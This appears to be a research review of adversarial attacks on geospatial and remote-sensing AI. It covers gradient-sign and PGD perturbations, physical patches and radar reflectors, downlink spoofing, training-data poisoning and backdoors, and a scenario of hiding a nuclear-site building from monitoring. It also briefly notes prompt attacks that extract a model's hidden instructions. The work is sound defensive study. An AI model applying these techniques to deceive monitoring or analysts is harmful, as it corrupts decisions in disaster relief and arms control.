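# The security of geospatial AI models against adversarial attacks, and why research on it remains thin

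## What geospatial AI models do and how they can be fooled

A geospatial AI model is a machine-learning model trained on data tied to places on Earth, such as satellite images, radar, maps or location records. Most are used for remote sensing, which means measuring the Earth's surface or atmosphere from a distance, usually by satellite, aircraft or drone. They count ships in harbours and mark collapsed houses after earthquakes, in far more imagery than people could look through.

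These models make ordinary mistakes, but people can also trick them. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. An adversarial attack is any deliberate attempt to make a model err, including by corrupting the data it learns from. By 2014 researchers had shown that tiny changes to ordinary photographs could mislead the best image-recognition models of the day. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed to be the first such study on satellite images in visible light.

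### From the ground to a decision

According to the European Space Agency (ESA), sunlight reflected off the ground passes through the air to a sensor on its Sentinel-2 satellites, which splits the light into 13 spectral bands, from blue to shortwave infrared. The Disasters Charter's *Sentinel-2*, a technical page from the agreement under which space agencies share images after disasters, gives the ground sample distance (the width of ground that one pixel covers) as 10, 20 or 60 metres, depending on the band. Each value has 12 bits of precision, or 4,096 possible brightness levels. The satellites send their data by radio to stations in Italy, Spain and Norway. When no station is in range, they can send it by laser to a relay satellite in a higher orbit, according to ESA's *Data flow*.

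Raw satellite data, known as Level-0, must be corrected before it can be laid over a map. ESA's *Products and Algorithms* describes the steps. Software first unpacks the data and roughly aligns the bands. It then converts the sensor's readings into calibrated measurements of light and refines the viewing geometry against known points on the ground. At Level-1C, it fits the image to a map grid, which removes the distortions of terrain and viewing angle, and marks clouds and water. Finally, Level-2A processing removes the estimated effect of the atmosphere and sorts every pixel into classes such as cloud, vegetation or snow. EO Toolbox's *Processing Levels* dates worldwide coverage at this level to December 2018.

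Automatic checks run on each product, and only Levels 1C and 2A reach users, according to ESA's *Processing Levels*. The raw data stay in a long-term archive, according to ESA's *Systematic Processing and Reprocessing Services*. If someone doubted a published image, ESA could in principle rebuild it from the raw data, so the archive has some value for security.

A user downloads the image and cuts it into patches of perhaps 256 by 256 pixels. At 10 metres per pixel, each patch is about 2.6 kilometres on a side. The model takes the patches and returns labels or a map. An analyst looks at the output, and sometimes at the image too, and advises whoever has to act.

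Commercial images take a similar route, often so quickly that people have little time to check whether they are genuine. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab set out to map the damage in Mandalay with AI. The first attempt failed because of clouds. Fortune (2025) reported that a Planet Labs satellite got a clear view some hours later, and that staff near Seattle were waiting for the data at about 11 at night.

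### Data and tasks

Optical images record reflected sunlight, and are called multispectral when they have more bands than a photograph's red, green and blue. Sharper images usually come with less coverage. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the WorldView-3 satellite, which resolves 0.3 metres per pixel but covers a small area at a time and returns to it infrequently. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends its own microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through the kind of cloud that hid Mandalay.

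Geospatial data also include maps and location records, which are not images. Maps store roads and building outlines, which people often trace from imagery. For example, the Disasters Charter's *Earthquake in Venezuela* offers building outlines that mappers drew from pre-earthquake images for OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. Location records come from phones, vehicles and ship transponders.

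Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, list 18 representative tasks for AI in the field, from removing clouds to estimating poverty. These are among the commonest:

| Task | What the model returns | What an error can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | One label for a whole image | "Farmland" for an airfield |
| Object detection | A box and a label for each object | No box around a parked aircraft |
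| Segmentation | A label for every pixel | Flooded streets mapped as dry |
| Change detection | The places that differ between two dates | A collapsed building marked as intact |
| Visual question answering | An answer in words | "No" when asked whether a ship is at the pier |

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, now do most visual question answering. Developers also increasingly start from a geo-foundation model, a large model trained once on broad geographic data and then adapted to many tasks. *GeoFM* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes work on these models as an emerging field that could reshape the whole discipline.

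### What rests on the answers

Two earthquakes struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. Within hours, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) started an assessment that combined satellite images, AI damage detection, and models of ground shaking and building strength. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that two days after the disaster, the agency estimated direct physical damage at US$6.7 billion. On 29 June it estimated 1.2 million tonnes of rubble, which it raised to 2.1 million by mid-July using sharper images and inspections on the ground. The assessment helped the government decide which municipalities to prioritise and where to send engineers.

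The first estimate of the rubble was little more than half the later one, even though nobody had attacked anything. It is impossible to say how much of the gap came from the AI, because the estimate also relied on engineering assumptions. UNDP had warned from the start that its estimates needed checking in the field, and the checking worked. Such checks are harder where inspectors cannot go. In South Lebanon, UNDP used high-resolution images and an AI workflow to assess war damage building by building, and put the direct cost at US$1.38 billion as of 29 April 2026, according to Qehaja in *Better crisis data, faster recovery*.

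Armies use the same techniques. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) names two established military functions for computer vision, which are detecting change over wide areas and following vehicles, vessels and launchers over time. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, acknowledges that American analysts still mostly scan imagery by hand, so fooling a model today may not fool the agency that runs it. Pierson argues for faster adoption, with machines scanning first and people scanning only by exception. Analysts might then never see an object that the model misses.

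Chinese researchers have gone further towards automation, at least in tests. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* describes a system in which a language model divides a request such as "analyse port operations" into ship detection, vessel classification and other tasks, and assigns each to a specialised tool. In a port-monitoring test, the system cut the analysis time from 342 seconds to 198. If the detector missed a ship, the later steps would presumably miss it too.

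The data themselves are sensitive. Sharp images show airfields, ports and power stations, and governments classify many of these images, which also limits who can study the models trained on them. Phone records can reveal where a person sleeps and whom they visit. Even data that name nobody contain personal information. Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* that researchers identify slums from the look of the buildings in satellite images. People have little say over images taken of their land from above. Property law keeps strangers off the land, but Rolf and colleagues observe that it does not clearly extend to such images.

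### Small changes that add up

In the classic adversarial example, an attacker alters an image so slightly that a person cannot see the difference, but the model's answer changes completely. Xu and colleagues show an overhead image of an aeroplane that the neural network AlexNet labels as a runway after a slight alteration. The attack is targeted if the attacker wanted "runway" in particular, and untargeted if any wrong answer would do.

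The attacker works under a limit, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. A common choice is 2/255 of the full brightness range, or two steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for spending that budget, the fast gradient sign method:

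x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL to find whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The method ignores the gradient's size and changes every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training instead adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and has to use a stand-in model or the target model's answers.

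A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it takes an image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 values in all. It multiplies every value by a weight, adds up the products, and reports a ship if the total is above zero. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let ε be 2/255.

An attacker who wants the ship to vanish lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by less than a hundred-thousandth, but all of them push the same way:

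196,608 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.54

Now let a coin flip decide the direction of each change. The changes are exactly as large as before, but most of them cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values, and the square root of 196,608 is about 443. One standard deviation of the effect is therefore

443 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0035

If the classifier uses the usual logistic function to turn its score into a probability, a score of 1.0 means a 73% chance of a ship. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.54 and the chance to 37%, so the ship goes unreported. The random change leaves the chance at 73%. Coin-flip noise would typically have to shift each value by nearly 900 brightness steps to match the attack, but the image has only 256 brightness levels.

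A model's accuracy on noisy images is therefore almost no evidence of its safety from attack. An attacker deliberately aligns the changes to an image with the model's weights, which sensor noise would do only by chance. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under the gradient-sign attack. A neural network trained on images with random plus-or-minus changes still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, barely better than the 89.4% for a network without that training. These attacks could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is a lot, but a digit image has only 784 pixels to spread the change over. On a large photograph, changing each value by a single brightness step was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time.

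Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models around any given image. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks' response changed slope significantly more often between an image and its gradient-sign counterpart than in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The worked example is therefore correct for linear models but only a rough guide to deep ones, although the attack works on both.

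The bends do have a practical consequence. A gradient computed at the original image goes stale as the attacker moves away from it, so it pays to take small steps and compute it afresh each time. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test:

x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

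The step size α is usually smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Proj limits each pixel's total change from the original to at most ε, and in practice it also keeps values within the valid brightness range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five small test images, and the final losses for each image were similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better. They could not rule out rare, more damaging points that the search had missed, so withstanding this difficult test does not prove that a model is safe.

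### How overhead images differ from photographs

All of this comes from research on digits and everyday photographs. Overhead images differ from those in ways that can help or hinder an attacker.

Scale is the most obvious constraint on physical attacks against models that analyse satellite images. Czaja and colleagues give the example of the IKONOS satellite, whose images can span 11.3 kilometres at a resolution finer than a metre. An attacker with access to the image file can still alter every pixel slightly, but one working on the ground can change only a few small areas. The objects of interest are also small. Even at 0.3 metres per pixel, a car is only about 15 pixels long and 6 wide, which leaves little room for a pattern on its roof.

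A satellite images the ground from almost directly above and at a nearly constant altitude, so an attacker can predict how large an object will appear far better than with a street camera. But an overhead scene has no natural "up", so a painted pattern may appear in the image at any rotation. Haze and changing light also alter the colours that the sensor records.

Satellites usually return to the same place within days. A pattern painted once to fool a model has to keep working as crops grow, shadows move and snow falls. The repeated passes also help analysts, because an object that disappears on one date and returns on the next gives them a reason to look again.

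Extra spectral bands make physical attacks harder but can make digital ones easier. A paint that matches grass in visible light may look nothing like it in infrared, and real materials offer only certain combinations of band values. An attacker who edits the image file, however, has more values to change. With 13 bands, the 256 × 256 patch of the worked example would hold 851,968 values, and the aligned change would move the score by 6.7 instead of 1.54 if the weights stayed the same size. The usual budget ε, two steps out of 255 in an ordinary photograph, corresponds to about 32 steps in Sentinel-2's 12-bit data, so an attack within it can make changes much larger than the smallest difference the format records.

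Every pixel in a satellite image has known coordinates. An attacker can look up when a satellite will pass and how large a target will appear in its images. Defenders can use the coordinates to compare an image with last month's image of the same spot, or with a radar scan from another satellite.

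## Threat models: who could attack, where and to what end

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what limits them. Calling a geospatial AI model "vulnerable" means little without a threat model. An attack that requires a few tins of paint calls for different defences from one that requires the passwords to a ground station.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who wants to stop a detector from finding the cars in one chosen place, whatever the weather. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. They have no access to the images, but they can print adversarial patches and lay them on or around the cars. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers one area and is optimised to mislead a model.

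For digital attacks, researchers often write the threat model as a formula. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) does so for change-detection models. In simplified form, the attacker tries to

maximise L( f(X₁ + δ₁, X₂ + δ₂), Y ), with |δ_t| ≤ ε if image t is in A, and δ_t = 0 if it is not

Here X₁ and X₂ are the earlier and later images, δ₁ and δ₂ are the attacker's changes to them, f is the model and Y is the correct answer. The loss L represents the attacker's goal, the budget ε limits the changes, and A specifies whether the attacker can access the earlier image, the later one or both. An attacker with access to both may change each by up to ε. The attacker's knowledge determines how well they can solve the problem.

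### Where an attacker can get in

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) points out that a physical attack requires access only to the place being photographed, not to the image files that a digital attack would alter. The paper considers an attack on a cloud detector that runs on board a satellite. ESA's PhiSat-1 mission used such a detector to save bandwidth by sending down clear images and withholding cloudy ones. A pattern on the ground that the detector mistook for cloud would keep the whole image from reaching Earth, so no analyst could notice the deception. An effective pattern had to be about 100 by 100 pixels, which at 20 metres per pixel means painting four square kilometres. The researchers could not afford to build one, although they note that some airports and solar farms are larger.

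An attacker can target radar by setting out corner reflectors, metal shapes that bounce the signal back towards the satellite and appear as bright spots. The attacker in *SAIPAS* (2025) knows the model and the radar's technical specifications but, unlike in earlier attacks, does not know the angle from which the satellite will look. This attacker also needs time to work out where to place each reflector and which way to point it. An attacker on the ground also cannot control how often a satellite looks, so Czaja and colleagues allowed the target model several observations of the same place.

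*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that adds fog to an image by computer. The attacker generates the fog from Perlin noise, a standard method for making natural-looking textures, and blends it into the image. To do the same in the air, the attacker would have to shape a fog bank to a precise design just as the satellite passed, so in practice this is an attack on the image file. Its advantage is that an analyst who notices something odd may blame the weather. Real smoke can also hide a site, but it hides it from people as well as models.

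**The sensor and downlink.** In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied how an enemy might hide a valuable object from US military AI. They think it unlikely that anyone could inject noise directly into a remote camera. Radar is more exposed because it detects echoes, and someone on the ground who can track the sensor very accurately can transmit false ones. That attacker could put noise or false objects anywhere in the image and deceive people as well as models, so they would have no reason to use a signal that fools only AI.

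The data then travel to Earth by radio. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Earth-observation satellites do not secure this link effectively, so an attacker with commercially available equipment can drown out the true signal with a false one. According to a wider review of satellite downlinks by Salkield et al. (2023), the feasibility of attacks depends partly on the attacker's budget.

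To tamper with archived images, an attacker needs permission to change files on the server or control of the software that processes them. Old images are worth attacking because change detection compares them with new ones, so altering the "before" picture can also spoil the result. An intruder could do that long before the event they want to hide. The main limit on such attacks is that other records exist for comparison. Users have already downloaded the images, other companies have photographed the same place, and ESA keeps the raw Sentinel-2 data.

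**Labels and volunteered maps.** Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker could do this by making a false edit to OpenStreetMap, whose building outlines can serve as labels. But other volunteers can undo the edit, and the attacker seldom knows which developer will download the map, or when. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project*, at the American university William & Mary, tests poisoning attacks and defences because researchers know relatively little about how well models trained on satellite images would withstand such attacks.

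Many developers download the weights (parameters) of a trained model and adapt it to their own task. Whoever publishes those weights could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears. This would work only if the target chose that model and the backdoor survived the adaptation. Attackers who publish nothing can also download the same model as the target and use it as a surrogate, or stand-in, to design an attack, hoping that the attack will transfer (also work on the target's version).

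**The query interface.** Many models answer questions or classify images for outside users. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes some attacks that need the model's raw outputs or its probabilities for each class, and others that need its predictions and a sample of its training or validation data, which the attacker uses to build a surrogate model. An owner can make both kinds harder by returning only a label and capping the number of queries. A military detector on a closed network may offer outsiders no interface.

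Querying a model is mostly a form of reconnaissance. An attacker can upload an altered image and see whether it fools the model, but this doesn't change the operator's own image of the site. To change that image, the attacker still has to paint something at the site, use a transmitter to interfere with the sensor, or gain access to the image files.

### He's four scenarios and Rao's life cycle

Two threat analyses cover much of this ground from different directions. Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, considers satellite analysis for arms control. He, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, prepared it for a scientific conference on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It names four scenarios, which the table explains with an invented example of each:

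| Scenario | What the attacker does | Example in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | The model learns to ignore one type of missile shelter |
| Model evasion | Alters what the model sees | The model misses a launcher under patterned netting |
| Data inference | Works out what the training data contained | A state learns which of its sites the inspectors have studied |
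| Model extraction | Copies the model, usually by querying it | The state tests its camouflage on the copy |

Data inference and model extraction do harm by revealing information, not by changing the model's answers. That information can also make a later evasion attack easier.

The evidence on the four kinds of attack is uneven. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites studies of evasion and poisoning with satellite or aerial images, but the works it cites on inference and extraction deal with machine learning in general. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) does provide satellite evidence on inference. It reports that someone who has a building classifier's parameters can work out which city's images trained it.

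He also proposes a six-part defence: controlling the quality of data and models and access to them, making the systems more robust, improving the satellites' monitoring, training the people involved, adapting risk management, and planning for failures. This breadth makes sense because improving the model alone would not stop somebody from copying it.

Rao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, instead follow a large geographic model through its life. They find risks at five stages:

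- **Pre-training.** The model can memorise home addresses. It might also connect a building with people who mentioned it on social media, and name them when a user uploads a photograph and asks who lives there.
- **Fine-tuning.** An attacker can slip malicious instructions, including backdoors, into the data that developers use to adapt the model.
- **Serving and tools.** Users' requests collect on a central server, where an intruder could also steal the weights. A model with access to geographic databases might disclose the passwords to them.
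- **Prompts.** A cleverly worded request can make the model reveal its training data or its hidden instructions, or query a private database.
- **Feedback.** Developers use people's ratings to improve models, so a flood of misleading ratings could teach a model false geography or controversial geopolitical statements.

The biggest omission in Rao and colleagues is the physical world, with no entry for a painted roof, a radar reflector or a false downlink. This is because they define security as the protection of sensitive information, which directs attention to leaks more than to false data entering the system. The four-scenario scheme in He explicitly includes physical attacks but has no separate place for prompts, feedback or connected tools. That gap will matter more as vision-language models and automated agents take over more of the analysis.

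He's scenarios also classify attacks by their effect on the model. A painted roof and a spoofed downlink both count as evasion, but encryption would stop only the spoofing. A defender therefore also needs a list of entry points.

### One building site, three attackers

Suppose a state is secretly building a 60-by-40-metre hall at a nuclear site. A monitoring agency gets one new image of the site a week and runs a change detector on it. Analysts look only at the places the detector flags.

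Such analysts look for new buildings. Lewis, one of the analysts in SPIE's *Satellite warriors*, explains that they never see a nuclear weapon and must draw conclusions from infrastructure, such as a growing factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides the work into establishing context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. An attacker who fools the model disrupts the analysis, but the analysts still have what they already know about the site.

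**An attacker who controls only the ground** could paint an adversarial patch on the roof. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the roof covers about 200 by 133 pixels, which is plenty of room for a pattern. In a Sentinel-2 image, at 10 metres per pixel, it covers only 6 by 4. The attacker would also need to hide the excavation, foundations and cranes, which are visible before there is a roof to paint. A pattern that works on optical images would also not work on radar images.

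The pattern has to work every week. If it succeeds 90% of the time and each week is independent, the chance of getting through 26 weeks undetected is

0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06

With a 99% success rate, the chance rises to 77%. The odds would be better if failures clustered, for example in snowy weeks. Still, a building is a much better candidate for a patch than a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, on a vehicle filmed by surveillance video at 30 frames per second, a patch with a 99% success rate would fail about every 3.3 seconds. They conclude that patches large enough to work from a distance, perhaps the size of football fields, suit only objects that rarely move.

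The state could more easily put up an ordinary-looking warehouse and do the sensitive work there. The model would flag the warehouse, but neither the model nor the analyst would detect the work inside.

**An attacker who can alter files** could add a faint perturbation to each new image so that the change detector reports nothing. Anyone who opened the file would still see the hall. A cruder method would be to copy the empty ground from an old image and paste it over the hall, which would deceive people too. Shadows and seasons would have to match, but this takes only ordinary image editing and no knowledge of the model.

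The perturbation's one clear advantage is that it is easier to deny. If somebody later spots the hall, the miss looks like an ordinary model error, whereas a pasted field is obviously forged. With either method, the attacker must repeat the work every week, and one clean image from another supplier could expose the tampering.

**An attacker who can add training labels** must act before the agency trains its model. A simple attack is to mark many finished halls as bare ground in a map the developers use. That may make the model worse everywhere at finding halls, which the developers could notice when they test it.

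A backdoor is more selective. Lanier and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to use one to hide buildings. They placed a patch only on training images without buildings, so that the model would learn to associate the patch with empty land, and then placed it on buildings in the test images. Every label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. In their tests, however, the attack was very weak.

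A successful backdoor could work on images from any supplier, without the state having to break into files every week. But the state would still have to put the trigger on its own roof, so it needs to control the site as well as the training data. It would also have to start early, without knowing whether the agency would use the poisoned data or later retrain the model on clean data.

### Does the attacker know the model?

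Much of the research assumes a white-box attacker. Du and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that it shows the defender how damaging an attack could be, and that it is realistic when the target uses an open-source model. In their car-detector study, they add that an attacker might obtain a closed model and reverse-engineer it.

The worst-case argument justifies assuming full knowledge of the model when testing defences, because a defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance fails once the secret leaks. The argument that attackers would realistically have such knowledge is weaker than it looks. In the cloud-detector study, Du and colleagues call full knowledge realistic because the designers of the satellite's model had published details of it and its training data. But Du and colleagues trained their own version from that published design, so they knew the exact parameters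 of their copy, not those of the model in orbit. An attacker in the same position would need the attack to transfer from the copy to the model in orbit.

*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) argues that black-box attacks matter more in practice, because attackers usually cannot see a deployed model's internals, including its parameters. Military and intelligence models are obvious examples.

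How much protection does secrecy give? Zhang and colleagues tested five levels of knowledge on a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time on clean images. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method throughout:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The parameters themselves | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
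| Neither | 18% |

Hiding everything from the attacker saved the defender only ten percentage points. Blurring this uninformed attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor saved another two. But the images were everyday photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that such uniform data made it easy to build a good surrogate. A classified model trained on images from an unusual sensor might be much harder to imitate. They still recommend keeping parameters and training data secret, while weighing the drawbacks.

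Most real attackers probably know some of the model but not all of it. An agency may keep its finished model secret but build it on public weights, so an attacker would know those weights and have to guess the rest. White-box results are a useful warning to such an agency, but they do not predict how often an outsider would succeed.

### Can the attacker change every pixel?

The classic perturbation alters the whole image, so an attacker can't apply it physically with paint. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker would first have to break into the computer network that carries the images, and could then do more destructive things than fool a classifier. Du and colleagues take a similar view in the car-detector study, and see digital attacks mainly as a source of examples for training more robust models.

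Many of the scenarios that papers on digital attacks use as motivation are open to a strong objection, which is that an intruder could simply delete the images, replace them or change the model's output directly. Someone who can change "ship" to "no ship" in the results doesn't need to compute gradients to fool the model.

The objection has limits. An intruder may value staying hidden more than doing damage, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one could manipulate data subtly while keeping a foothold in the network. An intruder may also have access to the image files but not to the results, for example when an image supplier is compromised but its customer is not. Other people don't need to break in because they supply the images themselves. A farmer who sends in drone photographs to support an insurance claim can edit them first. If a model assesses the claim, a perturbation invisible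 to human reviewers may be safer for the farmer than a crude forgery.

Whole-image attacks are therefore most plausible where the attacker supplies the images, and least plausible where they must first break into a well-guarded network.

### From possible attacks to likely ones

Threat analysis can show that an attack is possible, what it would require and which defence would block it. But the number of entry points does not indicate how often attackers will use them. The four scenarios from He and the five stages from Rao and colleagues have no probabilities attached, and neither analysis provides a basis for calculating them.

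Unlike most researchers, Zhang and colleagues consider what attacks cost and what alternatives attackers have. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because there are usually cheaper and more effective ways to hide them. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that the published examples were selected from the best results.

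Their conclusion is narrower than it may sound. They set aside digital attacks because these require a break-in, without showing that such attacks are impractical. They also left out decoys. A rival that could not hide its launchers might still deploy enough fake ones to overwhelm analysts with false alarms and make the model useless.

To assess the threat realistically, Zhang and colleagues recommend finding out whether an adversary wants to interfere with a given system, what they could plausibly do, what it would cost them, and what countermeasures would cost the defender. Experiments on models help show what an adversary could do and, in part, what countermeasures would cost. Learning an adversary's intentions takes intelligence work, and the cost of an attack depends on factors such as paint, radio equipment and the security of the supplier's network.

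## Digital experiments: altering the input to a model

In a digital experiment, researchers take images from a public dataset, alter the values in the files and count how often a model makes mistakes. They don't have to paint objects or capture new satellite images, so they can try many attacks on the same pictures and measure the effect of each one exactly. But they assume that the attacker can already edit the file. The experiments differ mainly in how much the attacker must also know about the model.

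### Images that fool many models

After the 2018 study by Czaja and colleagues, other researchers tested more networks and more kinds of sensor. Xu and colleagues report that images altered to fool AlexNet also lowered the accuracy of deeper networks, by varying amounts. Hyperspectral images, which record light in many narrow bands, were easy to attack. In one example with an ε of 0.04, a network's accuracy fell to 35%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the large number of values per pixel and the shortage of training images. SAR images altered to fool one model tended to fool others more readily than altered optical images did. An analyst who checks a doubtful photograph against radar therefore cannot assume that the radar model is safer, though an attacker would still have to alter both images.

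Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, tried to make attacks transfer reliably between models. They observed that the first layers of different networks respond to an image in similar ways, even when their later layers differ. Their Mixup-Attack averages ten training images from ten categories into a composite. It then alters the input image over five steps so that the surrogate's first layers respond to it more as they do to the composite. The loss also includes the usual term that pushes the surrogate's prediction away from the correct label.

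In one test, Xu and Ghamisi attacked the network Inception-v3, using ResNet18 as the surrogate. Inception-v3 misclassified 32% of the aerial photographs under an ordinary iterative attack. Adding the composite raised this to 65%, and adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised it to 71%. The share misclassified by the surrogate itself fell from 100% to 83%.

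They also published UAE-RS, a set of altered images, so that others could test their own models. Fifteen classifiers that were not used to create the altered images scored 90% to 98% on the original aerial photographs and 17% to 41% on the altered ones. However, the surrogate and the targets seem to have been trained on the same images, so the attacker knew more than the term "black box" suggests.

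Segmentation models were harder to fool, and the damage varied. Xu and Ghamisi measured the damage with the F-score, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses things or reports ones that are not there. One model's mean F-score fell from 84 to 15 on aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, while another's fell only from 78 to 65 on satellite images of Zurich.

Xu and colleagues use "universal" in their title to mean that one altered image fools many models. Other researchers use the word for one pattern that works on many images, which suits an attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for each image. Xu and colleagues report that universal attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer transferred less well between models, and they describe making such targeted attacks transferable as an open problem.

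### Change detection: strong attacks that rarely transfer

In August 2026, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi studied a more complicated task in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*. A semantic change detector also labels the land cover at each changed pixel before and after the change, such as cropland replaced by buildings. The model produces a land-cover map for each date and a mask of the changed pixels, then combines these into its final output.

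The six models tested were two convolutional networks, two transformers and two newer state-space models. The four datasets ranged from city scenes at 10 centimetres per pixel to Landsat scenes of dry land at 30 metres per pixel. The attacker had white-box access and used projected gradient descent on both images at once, with ε at 2/255 and ten steps of 0.5/255.

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi used an F-score that counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model both noticed the change and named the land cover correctly. Averaged over the datasets, the six models scored between 61.5 and 76.0 on clean images and between 8.0 and 11.3 under attack. The attack success rate here is the share of the clean score that the attack destroys:

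success = (F_clean − F_attacked) / F_clean

The mean success rate was 88.1%, and even the least affected model lost 85.2% of its score.

Random noise reduced the models' performance by at most 0.05%. This comparison slightly overstates the attack's advantage, because the typical noise value was only a quarter of the limit. But in the earlier linear example, noise had to be hundreds of times larger than the attack to do the same damage, so a fourfold difference is unlikely to explain the result. Shifting the images by up to one pixel reduced performance by 1.4% to 3.2%. The single-step gradient-sign attack reduced it by 47% to 60%, so recomputing the gradient at each step made the multi-step attack far stronger.

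The attack mainly damaged the labels. The mask of changed pixels lost only 23% to 32% of its own F-score, so the models still found many of the places that had changed but mislabelled the change. This attack would work poorly against the agency that monitors the nuclear site, because an analyst will still look at a flagged change even if the model labels the new hall "woodland". It would do more harm to a programme that adds up the labels automatically, for example to estimate how much forest has become farmland.

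To hide the hall, an attacker has to make the model miss the change. The standard attack made models miss between 2% and 44% of the changed pixels they had found on clean images, depending on the model and dataset. When the attack aimed at the mask instead, the mask's F-score fell by 70% to 86%. Because that attack was untargeted, the drop reflects both missed changes and false ones. Under the standard attack, one model reported change on 67% of unchanged cropland pixels. False alarms on that scale could make a detector useless, but its operator would also notice that something was wrong.

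The experiment also supports the idea that old images are worth attacking. When the attacker could alter only the earlier image, the output for that date lost 84% to 91% of its score, and the output for the later date, whose image was untouched, lost 30% to 59%. The results were similar when the attacker could alter only the later image. A model that compares a clean new image with a corrupted old one can therefore produce an incorrect map of the present.

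Yu, Xu and Ghamisi then tested the images they had altered to fool one model on the other five. Mean success fell from 88.1% to 4.4%. The highest rate was 26.6%, between two transformers that use the same type of encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into internal features. In the opposite direction, the rate for that pair was 12.8%. Between the two state-space models, which also have related encoders, it was 10% to 12%. Without these two pairs, the average falls to 2.8%, so attacks transferred between unrelated models did about as much damage as shifting the images by a pixel.

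### Steering a vision-language model towards a chosen answer

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, had much more success without access to the target model, and with a targeted attack. They alter one picture, for example of houses, so that a vision-language model describes the content of a second picture, for example a car park, while a person still sees houses.

GeoThreat uses as its surrogates five CLIP-type image encoders, which developers train to match pictures with captions. Each encoder divides a picture into small squares, or patches, and produces one list of numbers summarising the whole picture and one describing each patch in context. GeoThreat steers both kinds of list towards those of the target picture, because the meaning of an overhead image depends on small objects as well as the general layout.

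For the global part, the attack makes the summary of the altered picture point in the same direction as the summary of the target picture. For the local part, it first chooses which patches to work on. An encoder's attention weights indicate which patches contribute to the summary. Fu and colleagues combine them with a gradient that measures how strongly each one could move the summary towards the target, and keep the top half of the patches. Each chosen patch then gets its own goal, a blend of the target's patches that gives most weight to the ones it already resembles. For one encoder, the loss is

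L = [1 − cos(g, g_target)] + 0.5 × [1 − average of cos(p_i, r_i)]

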